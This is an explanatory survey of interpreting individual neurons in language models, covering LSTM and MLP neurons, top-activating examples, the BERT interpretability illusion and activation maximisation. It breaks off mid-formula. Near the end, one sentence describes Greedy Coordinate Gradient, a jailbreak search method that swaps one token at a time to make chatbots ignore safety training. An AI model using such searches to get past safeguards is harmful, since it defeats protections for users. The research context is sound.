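# Interpreting Individual Neurons in Language Models: Visualisation, Ablation and Transfer Tests

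## What a neuron is and three ways to study one

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. To do this, the network computes a huge number of intermediate values. Researchers call many of these values neurons, or units, by loose analogy with brain cells. A neuron's activation is the value it takes at a given point in a given input. Neuron-level interpretation is the attempt to describe what an individual neuron does. For example, one neuron's activation might rise inside quotation marks, and another's on French text.

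Researchers have studied neurons in text models since about 2015, first in recurrent networks and later in transformers, the design behind today's large models. They mostly use three methods: finding the inputs that activate a neuron most, removing the neuron, and testing whether its value alone can solve a task the model never trained on.

### How a model predicts the next token

Models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. A last linear step turns the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one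 and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

Training adjusts the network's weights to give a higher probability to the token that comes next in the training text. Nobody specifies what any intermediate value should stand for, so if a neuron has a meaning, someone has to find it after training.

### Which numbers count as neurons

The early studies used a recurrent network called the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text one step at a time and carries a memory forward. For a single unit at step t, the update is:

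c_t = f · c_(t−1) + i · g

h_t = o · tanh(c_t)

Here c is the cell state, the unit's internal memory, and h is the hidden state, which the rest of the network receives. The candidate g is new content that could be added to c. The gates f, i and o lie between 0 and 1 and control, respectively, how much of the old c the unit keeps, how much of g it adds and how much it outputs. When f is 1 and i is 0, c stays the same.

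Studies differ on whether "the neuron" is a unit's cell state c or its hidden state h. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, coloured text by tanh(c). Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, took tanh of the cell state at the end of a passage, which gave them 4,096 units. The choice matters a good deal when visualising a neuron, because h stays near zero while the output gate is shut, however large c is. It matters much less for ablation. Other units receive this one's signal only through h, so clamping either c or h to zero for a whole sentence has the same effect on the network's output.

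Transformers have no such memory cell. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have produced. A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, usually called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), then works on each token separately:

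h = f(W_in x + b)

MLP(x) = h_1 w_1 + h_2 w_2 + … + h_n w_n

The vector x is the residual stream after a rescaling step, W_in is a matrix of learned weights, b is a vector of learned offsets, and f is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. Many models also add a constant vector to the output. An MLP neuron is one entry h_j, taken after the nonlinearity and before the multiplication by w_j. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. GPT-2 medium, a small model by current standards, has 98,304 neurons in total (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*).

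In the formula, every MLP neuron has an input side and an output side. Row j of W_in determines which inputs activate neuron j, and the vector w_j determines what it adds to the stream when it is active. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) calls these vectors a key and a value. We can use the output side to predict the neuron's direct effect on a token's logit without running any text. If u is the vector that the last linear step uses to score that token, the effect is h_j times the dot product of w_j and u, leaving aside the final rescaling and whatever later layers do in response. Gurnee and colleagues found examples of both sides, including a neuron that activates almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma and another that lowers the probability of years (whole numbers between 1700 and 2050).

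What a neuron detects can differ from what it writes. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that could detect "Ireland" and write "Dublin". Someone who looked only at the texts that activate it would call it an Ireland neuron and miss that it writes "Dublin".

Most recent open models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, use a gated MLP, in which each neuron has two input vectors:

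h_j = Swish(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

Swish is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. Gemma uses a similar function, GELU. The neuron is still one scalar multiplied by one output vector, and *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) defines it that way. But the second factor can be negative, so the same neuron can add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another. Gerstner and Schütze also point out that flipping the signs of both w_in and w_j doesn't change the neuron's behaviour. "High" and "low" are therefore partly conventional for a gated neuron, and a study that inspects only the highest values covers only one end of the neuron's range.

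### Why some axes are special

Much of the literature uses "neuron" more broadly. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) defines a neuron as a single dimension of the output of any network component, so a layer of BERT base, an early transformer, has 768 neurons. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) had already treated the individual dimensions of a model's vector representations as neurons, and *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) applied the approach to BERT and other models of its time. In a transformer, those dimensions are in effect coordinates of the residual stream.

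In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) prefer to reserve the word "neuron" for axes in a privileged basis, where something in the architecture makes the axes different from all other directions. One way to check for a privileged basis is to rotate the space. We replace every vector x in the residual stream with Rx, where R is a rotation. We then multiply each matrix that writes to the stream by R, and replace each matrix W that reads from it with WR⁻¹. Every layer now computes WR⁻¹Rx, which equals Wx, so the model's predictions are identical even though each coordinate of the stream has become a mixture of the old ones. *ARO* (2026) confirms that this works exactly with RMSNorm, the rescaling step in many modern transformers, as long as the same rotation applies to the embeddings, all the layers and the output step.

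The trick fails inside the MLP because the nonlinearity acts on each entry separately. ReLU, for example, sets negative entries to zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The hidden layer's own axes therefore matter to the computation, and no adjustment of neighbouring weights can compensate for a general rotation of them. The same is true of LSTM cells, because the gates multiply each cell separately.

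In practice, the axes of the residual stream also matter to some degree. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a 200-million-parameter model in which 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached extreme values. If the axes were arbitrary, large features should spread over many coordinates. The researchers ruled out the rescaling step as the cause and found strong evidence against numerical rounding. The remaining candidate was Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the update to each weight separately and so favours the axes in which the weights are stored. A LessWrong post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, supports this explanation with a 12-million-parameter model that showed no privileged basis in the stream when trained with plain stochastic gradient descent. *Off-Axis, On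 Purpose* (2026) still gives the same explanation.

A stream coordinate still isn't equivalent to an MLP neuron. Elhage and colleagues also trained models with random rotations inserted between the stream and the layers, and these models learned essentially as well as the ordinary one. The special axes seem to be a by-product of training and not necessary for the computation.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for small sets of units that preserve its ability to match verbs to subjects when every other unit of the same kind is fixed at its average value. The sets were about 100 times smaller when the units were MLP neurons than when they were coordinates of the MLP's output. The researchers hypothesise that the privileged basis explains this difference. A privileged basis encourages meaningful properties to line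 up with neurons but does not guarantee it, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input.

### Three questions to ask of a neuron

One way to study a neuron is to find which inputs activate it. Researchers can search a corpus for the passages with the highest activations, or they can construct an input that makes the activation as high as possible, which is called activation maximisation. The first approach resembles single-cell recording in neuroscience. In 1959, Hubel and Wiesel looked for the visual stimuli that made a given cell in the cortex respond. The second approach came from computer vision. Sajjad and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which Erhan and colleagues adjusted synthetic images step by step to raise a chosen neuron's activation. This is harder with text, because a token can't change by a small amount.

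Ablation means replacing a neuron's activation with an uninformative value, such as zero or its average, and measuring the change in the model's behaviour. The obvious precedent is the lesion study, in which researchers infer what a piece of brain does from what an animal or patient can no longer do without it. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) took their approach explicitly from neuroscience and described two units as "grandmother cells", the neuroscientists' term for cells that carry one specific piece of information.

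An interchange intervention is more specific than ablation, which alone shows only that something went missing. While the model reads one input, the experimenter gives the neuron the value it takes on another. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) calls these inputs the base and the source. Suppose the base is "The parents", which should lead to "are", and the source is "The parent", which should lead to "is". If replacing one neuron's value shifts the model towards "is", that neuron carries grammatical number in a form the model uses.

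One way to study a neuron is to test what can be predicted from its value. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations while the model stays fixed. Probing is a transfer test when the property comes from a labelled task the model never trained on. This kind of test comes from language processing. In 2015, Kiros and colleagues trained a sentence encoder to predict neighbouring sentences, then fitted simple classifiers on its output to see what it had learned. Radford and colleagues followed the same procedure and found a single unit that tracks the sentiment of reviews. Keller and Eisenmann regard linear probing as essentially the same method neuroscientists use to decode information from brain scans, with the advantage that a model's activations are available exactly and in full.

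### Four things "this neuron represents X" can mean

The three questions have different answers, but the phrase "represents X" does not distinguish between them. It can mean that the neuron responds to X, that it responds only to X, that an observer can read X from it, or that the model uses it for X. Neuroscientists have the same problem. *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2024) sorts the evidence under four headings that overlap with these claims: sensitivity, specificity, invariance to other features, and functionality (something downstream uses the response).

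An invented example shows how much the first three claims can differ. Suppose there are 1,000 tokens, 100 of them French, and a neuron that is either on or off. It is on for 90 of the French tokens (90%) and 90 of the other 900 (10%). The neuron clearly responds to French, but not only to French, since half of the tokens it is on for are not French.

Pohl and colleagues measure sensitivity as the mutual information between feature and response, divided by the total uncertainty about the feature. For specificity, they divide it by the variability of the response instead. This neuron would score about 0.45 for sensitivity and 0.31 for specificity. A classifier that answers "French" whenever the neuron is on gets 900 of the 1,000 tokens right, the same score as a classifier that always answers "not French". On a test set that is half French, the first classifier still gets 90% right, but always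 answering "not French" gets only 50%, so a probe's accuracy means little without a baseline for comparison.

A response that seems to track X may instead track something that varies with X. Pohl and colleagues imagine researchers looking for how the brain represents an apple's ripeness, using a variety in which the red apples tend to be ripe. A response that tracks only colour would look like a response to ripeness and would predict it fairly well. Researchers can separate the two by varying colour and ripeness independently. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) adds that all such criteria are met to varying degrees, so there is rarely a yes-or-no answer to whether a response represents something.

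The fourth claim differs from the other three, as the MLP formula shows. A neuron's activation h_j depends only on its input side, so if we set its output vector w_j to zero and run the same text again, h_j does not change. The neuron's top-activating passages and the accuracy of every probe on it also stay the same, but the neuron no longer affects the rest of the model. Information is encoded in a neuron if somebody can read it from the activation, and it is used if the model's output depends on the neuron carrying it.

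In real networks too, the information that neurons encode only partly overlaps with the information the model uses. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) ranked the 768 coordinates of a multilingual BERT's word representations by their relevance to grammatical properties such as number and tense. They then modified the top-ranked coordinates to see whether the model's predictions changed. A simple ranking by differences in average value did not do especially well when evaluated with probes, but the model used the coordinates it picked out more than those from two probe-based rankings. Antverg and Belinkov also held that damaging the model's predictions is not enough to show use, and that changing the neurons should alter the prediction with respect to the property in question and leave the rest unchanged.

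## Finding the real text that activates a neuron most

The most direct way to learn what activates a neuron is to run a lot of text through the model and read the passages where the neuron's value is highest. Researchers call these passages the neuron's top-activating examples.

A researcher chooses a corpus, runs the model on it and records the neuron's activation at every token. They sort the tokens by activation and keep the k highest, each with some of the text around it. They colour every token in those passages by its activation, to show where the neuron turns on and off. Finally, somebody reads the passages, decides what they have in common and names the neuron.

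The method is efficient because one pass over the corpus covers every neuron in the model, and it needs no labelled data or prior guess about what a neuron detects. The weak step is naming what the neuron detects, because people easily find patterns in small sets of sentences, including patterns that reveal little about the neuron.

### Coloured text and ranked contexts in recurrent networks

Karpathy and colleagues used the colouring step without the ranking. They trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* or in the source code of the Linux kernel, then coloured text by the value of a single cell, from red at −1 to blue at +1. One cell started each line at a high value and decayed slowly until the next newline, so its value indicated the position in the line. Other cells turned on inside quotation marks, inside comments, or in the parentheses after an "if", and one activated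 more strongly as indentation deepened.

During training, the error signal reached back only 100 characters, yet the quotation cell tracked a passage of about 230. Karpathy and colleagues hypothesise that such cells develop on short passages and then generalise to longer ones. Their paper does not report how many cells were this easy to interpret, but an informal estimate from the same year was about 5%.

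*Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (Kádár and colleagues, 2016) introduced the ranking step to the study of recurrent networks, adapting it from work on images. The network had two halves that processed the same image captions, one trained to predict features of the image and the other to predict the next word. The researchers stored every unit's activation at every word and sorted each unit's activations, on the stated assumption that high activation indicates importance. They then read the top 20 contexts of three or five words.

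Many of the lists were coherent. One unit in the image half had "and a laptop", "cables on it" and "cords and cables" near the top of its list. A unit in the next-word half responded most strongly to a vehicle followed by a verb of motion, as in "other cars driving" and "watches cars racing". A researcher testing only for the topic or only for the grammatical pattern might have missed that the unit combined them.

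Kádár and colleagues also plotted some units' values word by word, which showed information missing from the ranked lists. One unit's top contexts all mentioned several foods. In one caption, its value was modest at "broccoli", fell during "on a", rose at "plate" and peaked at "potatoes". The unit seemed to respond most to a food that accompanies another food, so its value at "potatoes" depended on a word several steps earlier. A three-word window around the peak would have left out that word.

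### Choices that change the list

A neuron's apparent meaning can depend on how much text the researcher searches, as well as on the length of the window. Oba, Yoshinaga and Toyoda (2021), in *Exploratory Model Analysis Using Data-Driven Neuron Representations*, ran 82 million sentences from six corpora through BERT and kept the top 10,000 for each of its 9,216 hidden-state coordinates. In a separate run on Wikipedia alone, 96% of the entries in the average top-1,000 list were final after about 2 million sentences. Lists for units with very specific triggers kept changing for longer. A unit that peaked on phrases such as "United States" was still gaining entries after millions of sentences, so a small corpus is most likely to mislead researchers about the most specialised neurons.

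The size of k also matters, because nobody can read 10,000 sentences for each of 9,216 units. Oba and colleagues instead extracted the most frequent words, word patterns and parts of speech from each list. They named one unit the "noun neuron" because 91.7% of the words in its top sentences were nouns, against 27.7% in the whole collection. But the most frequent words were names such as "william" and "john", and the sentences were under four tokens long on average. "Nouns", "men's names" and "very short sentences" all describe this list, so we can't tell from the list alone which of them the unit responds to.

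Those sentences may be short partly because of how they were scored. Oba and colleagues ranked whole sentences by a unit's average activation over all their tokens. For all eight units they present as examples, the top sentences were on average shorter than the 18.9 tokens typical of the collection, and for two units shorter than four tokens. An average over four tokens varies more than an average over nineteen, so short sentences reach extreme values more easily. Ranking by the highest activation on any single token avoids this problem, but it can favour long passages, which give a neuron more chances to reach a high value.

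In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) found the token with the highest activation in each passage, then deleted text from the beginning for as long as the neuron kept at least 80% of its original activation. A news article about a baseball stadium in Oakland shrank to "while baseball stadiums can come and...", and the next word was "go", which this neuron's output vector promotes. For neurons like it, the top passages may share little except the next word, so a display that ends at the most activating token can hide the pattern.

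A list of the highest values also leaves out the lowest ones. This hardly matters for a ReLU neuron, whose lowest value is zero. But gated neurons, LSTM cells and BERT's hidden-state coordinates can have negative values, so they need a second list of the most negative ones.

Middle values can matter even more. If Karpathy and colleagues had ranked characters by the value of their line-position cell, the top examples would all have come from the beginnings of lines. A reader would have called the cell a start-of-line detector and missed the gradual decay that makes it a counter. The indentation cell would have looked like a detector of deeply nested code. To catch such graded behaviour, researchers need to show passages from the whole range of a neuron's activation, or at least a random sample alongside the top ones.

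Recent work still relies on top examples, though a language model now often reads them. For example, *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits each neuron into several components, called channels, and gives Gemini 2.0 Flash the vocabulary tokens associated with each channel and real passages on which it activates strongly. Gemini describes each channel separately, then combines these descriptions into one for the whole neuron. Describing the channels separately should help with neurons that have several unrelated triggers, since one trigger could otherwise fill the whole list of top examples.

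*DLM-Scope* (2026) applies the older form of the procedure to diffusion language models, which produce text by refining a whole passage over several steps. The labelling model receives the passages in order of activation, with the active words marked, and must summarise them in one sentence. The units are features from a sparse autoencoder (a separately trained network that re-expresses activations as a larger set of rarely active features), although the instructions call them neurons. As with neurons, the labels still depend on the corpus, on k and on the part of the activation range that the examples cover.

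### Counting when transformer neurons are on

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by counting all of a neuron's activations instead of reading only the highest few. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, did this for the MLP neurons of OPT, a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron's activation is either exactly zero or positive.

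In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons stayed at zero through over 20 million tokens of varied text. These "dead" neurons were all in the first half of the network. Voita and colleagues note that some may respond to patterns too rare to appear in their data. A list of top examples for a dead neuron would be meaningless, because its activation is zero on every passage.

Among the active neurons in the first half, the researchers looked for token detectors, which turn on for a few specific tokens whatever the context. A neuron qualifies if it turns on at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens appears, and if those tokens account for at least 95% of its activations. The second condition tests selectivity, and checking it requires the whole corpus. In the largest model, 5,351 neurons qualified. Most responded to variants of one word, such as "title", "Title" and "titles".

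Voita and colleagues then multiplied each detector's output vector by the vocabulary vectors to see which next tokens it promotes or suppresses. More than 80% of the detectors suppressed the tokens that activated them. For example, the neuron that detects "title" raised the scores of "holder" and "holders" and lowered that of "title". The researchers interpret this as the model removing information about the current word to predict the next one. Top-activating examples would have correctly identified the trigger but not shown that the neuron suppresses it.

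Other neurons depended mainly on a token's position in the text. To find them, Voita and colleagues measured the mutual information between position and whether the neuron was on:

I = (1/T) × Σ_p [ f_p log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f)) ]

T is the number of positions (2,048), f_p is how often the neuron is on at position p, and f is how often it is on overall. If position makes no difference, f_p equals f everywhere and the sum is zero. A neuron that is always on in the first half of the text and always off in the second scores log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. The researchers counted a neuron as positional if it scored above 0.05.

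In the second layer of the smallest model, ten positional neurons switched on and off at regular intervals, offset from one another so that together they covered every position. Some positional neurons behaved the same way on Wikipedia, mathematics problems and computer code. A shared topic in their top passages would not explain why they activate, but a reader might still find one because the openings of documents tend to resemble each other.

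These counts may not hold for other models. OPT's own 350-million-parameter version had no dead neurons, and Voita and colleagues point to a small design difference, the placement of its normalisation step. Many current models use gated neurons, whose activations are rarely exactly zero, so a researcher would have to choose a threshold for "on". The clearest results also come from early layers. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a similar decline in a method that compresses a neuron's top examples into a graph of trigger sequences. The graphs predict activations well in early layers and gradually worse in later ones.

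### The interpretability illusion in BERT

The best-known evidence against taking top examples at face value comes from the last layer of BERT. BERT places a special token at the start of every input, and researchers often use that token's final vector to represent the whole sentence. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) treated each of the vector's 768 coordinates as a neuron and ranked sentences by its value.

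In the first dataset, questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 included "What is the meaning behind the song 'Angel' by Eric Clapton?" and similar questions about Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. The neuron seemed to represent song titles, or perhaps this way of asking about them. In passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences instead described events and began with a date, such as "On 16 June 2006". In novels, they described characters taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Each list had an obvious theme, but the themes were unrelated.

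To find out how common this was, the researchers used four corpora with 624,712 sentences in total: the Quora questions, the Wikipedia passages, a random sample of Wikipedia, and the novels. Annotators marked any pattern they saw in sets of ten sentences. They knew which corpus a set came from but not whether its sentences were top-activating or random. Two annotators judged each set, and the table includes a pattern only where both found one.

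| Source of the ten sentences | Sets judged | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The gap between 80% and 14% shows that ranking by a neuron groups similar sentences, and that the annotators weren't just imagining themes in any ten sentences. But ranking by a random direction, an arbitrary mixture of all 768 coordinates, groups them just as well, so a coherent list is no evidence that a neuron has a special role in this vector. The themes also changed with the corpus, and the researchers counted about 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. The samples were small, with only five to eight neuron lists from each corpus.

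Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. One is that each corpus covers a narrow and distinctive part of English. A simple linear classifier could identify a sentence's corpus from its vector, with high accuracy for most corpora. If the corpora occupy different regions of the vector space, the sentences furthest along any direction will be of different kinds in each corpus.

That explains why the themes differ. The researchers suggest that the themes exist in the first place because of local coherence, meaning that BERT places similar sentences near each other. The sentences at the far end of a direction may therefore be neighbours and share a topic, even if that topic does not become more common along the direction as a whole. To test this, they compared the distances between a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours in the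 full space. The two sets of distances overlapped more for directions with a pattern than for those without (average scores of 0.026 and 0.010). The difference was clear overall but was not significant at the usual threshold in either Wikipedia corpus.

A few unusual sentences also appeared in many neurons' top-ten lists. One Quora question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in 56 of these lists, and the most unusual 1% of questions filled 48% of all top-ten places. The illusion remained when the researchers removed the most unusual 1% of sentences, and even the most unusual 10%.

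Their remaining explanation is annotator error. One annotator found 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another found 40 patterns in 25 sets and sometimes marked several in the same set.

Bolukbasi and colleagues also found that some of BERT's coordinates track something across all four kinds of text. They divided each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. Chance would produce such a trend for 1.7% of neuron–word pairs in a single corpus, but between 23% and 30% of pairs showed one in each corpus. 1.9% of pairs showed one in all four at once, also far more than chance would produce. These trends run through the whole range of activations and may not be visible in the top ten sentences.

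### How far the illusion extends

One reply is that the study examined coordinates of BERT's output vector rather than MLP neurons, although Vijayakumar (2022), in *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers*, lists it among analyses of feed-forward layers. No nonlinearity makes each axis of the output vector special, and Voita and colleagues give this as a reason to expect more meaningful features in MLP neurons. The reply works well against the comparison with random directions, because a result for nearly arbitrary axes may not hold for axes that matter to the computation. Researchers could settle the matter for MLP neurons by repeating the comparison with random mixtures of hidden-layer activations.

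The reply does much less to explain why a neuron's theme changes between corpora. Many MLP neurons are polysemantic, so a corpus that contains only one of a neuron's triggers will produce a list of examples that looks coherent but is incomplete. Bolukbasi and colleagues thought the effect also occurred in earlier layers, but they had checked only layers 2 and 7, and only informally.

Another reply is to use a broader corpus. Neo and colleagues searched 10,000 passages from the Pile, a collection that includes code, books and academic writing. They studied neurons whose output vectors strongly promote one token, and expected these to behave more consistently than the units in the BERT study. They examined 50 pairings of such a neuron with an attention head (one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer), and counted how many of the Pile's component datasets appeared among the neuron's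 top passages. The count was always at least two, and usually three to five. A pattern that holds across several kinds of text is better evidence than one from Quora alone, but this was a selected group of neurons, and Neo and colleagues accept that the illusion could return for a neuron whose strongest activations all come from one kind of text.

Oba and colleagues' results show that this can happen even in a very large mixed corpus. For one BERT unit, 82.2% of the top 10,000 sentences came from social media, which supplied only about 2% of the collection. The unit may be specific to social media, or it may respond almost as strongly to other text that the social media posts have pushed down the ranking.

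In the BERT study, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared each neuron's top-ten activations in pairs of corpora and found that the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other 62% of cases, every top sentence from one corpus scored higher than every top sentence from the other, so a merged top ten would come entirely from one corpus. Merging would hide the contradiction between the two lists, and with it the evidence that the neuron has a second pattern. It is safer to keep a separate list for each kind of text and compare them.

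### From a list to a claim about function

A neuron's top examples support a hypothesis about what activates it most strongly in a given corpus. The hypothesis is useful because it predicts how the neuron will respond to other text. If the top passages are all in French, new French text should activate the neuron strongly and similar text in other languages should not. Researchers can test these predictions by using fresh passages or synthetic inputs, or by scoring machine-written labels.

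The list of top examples provides very little evidence about selectivity. If a neuron is active on 1% of the tokens in a 5-million-token corpus, it is active on 50,000 tokens, and a list of 20 examples covers 0.04% of them. All 20 could be French even if most of the 50,000 are not. To find out whether the neuron is selective for French, a researcher has to look at the distribution of its activations over all tokens, French and non-French, as Voita and colleagues did for single words.

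The list also cannot show what the neuron does at moderate activations, which are the most common when it is on. A neuron's contribution to the residual stream is its activation times its output vector, so thousands of moderate activations could matter more to the model's overall performance than a handful of extreme ones. For this reason, Neo and colleagues list their exclusive focus on the maximum range as a limitation. Kádár and colleagues' assumption that high activation indicates importance is still a reasonable guide to where to look first.

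The list also contains no information about the neuron's effect on the output, as the MLP formula implies. Arora and colleagues studied a task where a model must name the capital of the state that contains a given city. They found small sets of MLP neurons that seem to carry out the step from city to state. Top examples might show that such neurons activate on the names of cities in Texas, for example, but not that the model relies on them. The evidence for that was that changing the neurons' activations changed the answer.

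## Constructing inputs that maximise a neuron's activation

A corpus search can only find existing text. A neuron can therefore look sensitive to grammar simply because the corpus contains no ungrammatical sentences, as Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) point out in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*. Activation maximisation avoids this problem by constructing the input, but it was designed for images and has needed several workarounds for text.

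### Gradient ascent on images

Researchers start with an image x made of random noise and run it through the network to get the neuron's activation, a(x). They then compute the gradient of a with respect to x, which shows how much the activation would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. They change all the pixels a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeat this many times:

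x ← x + η ∂a/∂x

Here η is the step size, and the network's weights stay fixed. As *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) notes, this process finds a local maximum at best, so a different starting image can lead to a different result.

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) argue that optimising an input to activate a neuron separates what causes the activation from what tends to appear alongside the cause. But plain gradient ascent mostly produces high-frequency noise that activates the neuron strongly and has no recognisable content. To get recognisable pictures, researchers can penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, require the image to keep activating the neuron after small shifts and rotations, or use a second model that has learned what realistic images look like. Stronger constraints give more realistic pictures,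 but they also make it harder to tell whether a detail comes from the neuron or from the constraint.

A single optimised image can also make a neuron seem more specialised than it is. For one neuron, the basic method produced an image of eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. When Olah and colleagues optimised several images at once and added a reward for differences between them, some had no eyes, but all had the texture of fur. Real images that activated the neuron supported this broader reading, including one of a spoon with a fur-like texture and colour.

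### Why the same steps fail on text

Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, point out that a pixel can change gradually from green to red, but nothing meaningful lies halfway between the words "green" and "red". Gradient ascent can still run on the tokens' embeddings, which are continuous vectors, but the resulting vector may not match any token, in which case it can't be read as text.

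Poerner and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between an optimised vector and the nearest real word's embedding was 0.24, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. When they replaced each vector with its nearest word, the resulting text activated the neurons less than the best text from a corpus.

### Mixing tokens with Gumbel-softmax

Poerner and colleagues got better results by optimising the choice of word instead of the embedding. We can write a word as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that word's position and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding matrix gives the word's embedding. If we replace the one-hot vector with a list of weights p that add up to 1, the input becomes a weighted mixture of embeddings, and gradient ascent can adjust the weights.

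The best mixture might still spread its weight over many words. The Gumbel-softmax trick pushes it towards a single one:

p_gumbel = softmax[(log p + g) / τ]

The vector g contains a random number for each word, calculated as −log(−log u), with u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With this noise, picking the word with the highest weight is equivalent to drawing a word at random from p. The temperature τ starts high and falls gradually. Without the noise, two words with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 at τ = 1 would have weights of about 0.98 and 0.02 at τ = 0.1. By the end, each position holds something very close to a real word.

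The researchers tested this on a rebuilt version of the two-part caption network that Kádár and colleagues studied. They chose 160 neurons at random from the output layers. In the half of the network that predicts the next word, each output neuron gives the score for one word. The constructed inputs activated the chosen neurons significantly more than the best inputs from a corpus search. For the neuron that scores "race", the best corpus phrase, "finish line at a horse", reached an activation of 9.45, while Gumbel-softmax produced "horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they", which reached 13.32.

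The second phrase is barely English, but unlike the corpus phrase, it shows that motorbikes also raise the score for "race". The researchers judged readability from examples like this one and did not test it with other readers. Their evidence for individual neurons comes only from output layers. Single hidden units in this network reach their maximum too easily for a useful comparison, so the researchers optimised groups of units in the hidden layers instead.

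The method worked much less well on BERT. Bäuerle and Wexler started the search from one of a neuron's ten most activating corpus sentences, but it often failed to increase the activation, even when it could change only one word. In one case the best possible word was "hands", but its weight fell early and never recovered, which left the search choosing between word fragments that barely activated the neuron. In another, "for" activated the neuron strongly but the words with the most similar embeddings did not. Gradient ascent relies on nearby inputs having similar activations, so it has little chance of finding a word like that. One successful run raised the activation from 0.0436 to 0.0570 but turned the sentence into gibberish.

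### Letting the input leave the vocabulary

In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) let the input vector take any value. They sampled 924 of BERT's 9,216 layer-output coordinates, which are neurons only in the broad sense, not MLP neurons. For each one, they placed a single free token between BERT's two special markers, optimised its vector with 5,000 steps of gradient ascent, and compared the result with every word in BERT's vocabulary.

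The optimised vectors reached an average activation of 42.5. The best single word for each neuron averaged 1.28, about 3% as much. The optimised vectors were only 1.29 times as long as the vectors of the best words, so length doesn't explain the gap.

The constructed inputs were also unreadable. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest word was 0.124, lower than the 0.15 between "sofa" and "unit". For one neuron, the nearest words were "triple", "slightest" and "serie". For 99.7% of the neurons, the nearest word wasn't the word that activated the neuron most.

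Baeumel and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that single neurons don't encode words and that describing them with words is unfaithful. In normal use, BERT only receives the embeddings of real tokens, so a neuron's behaviour in the space between them has no effect on how BERT processes text. A neuron that activated on "Paris" and on no other token would be a perfect Paris detector in practice, even if some vector that matches no word activated it thirty times as strongly. Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may be adversarial, like the noise patterns in images. They also compared them only with single words, so we don't know how the vectors would compare with the best corpus sentences.

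The method did produce readable results for groups of neurons. The researchers picked 100 words, found the neurons that each word activated most relative to each neuron's maximum, and optimised an input to activate the whole group. The word nearest to the result was never the original word with 10 neurons, but it was the original word 67% of the time with 250. This test is partly circular, because the word determined the group, but it shows that gradient ascent can recover a word when enough neurons constrain the result. Bäuerle and Wexler similarly recovered much of the original sentence, especially from early layers, when they tried to reproduce a whole layer's activations instead of maximising one neuron.

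### Searching over real tokens

A third approach never leaves real text. It comes from research on attacks that get chatbots to ignore their safety training, where a method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) searches for effective prompts by swapping one token at a time. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, adapted it to neurons and added a preference for fluent text. Their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), looks for a prompt t that maximises

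L(t) = a(t) − λ × (average cross-entropy of t)

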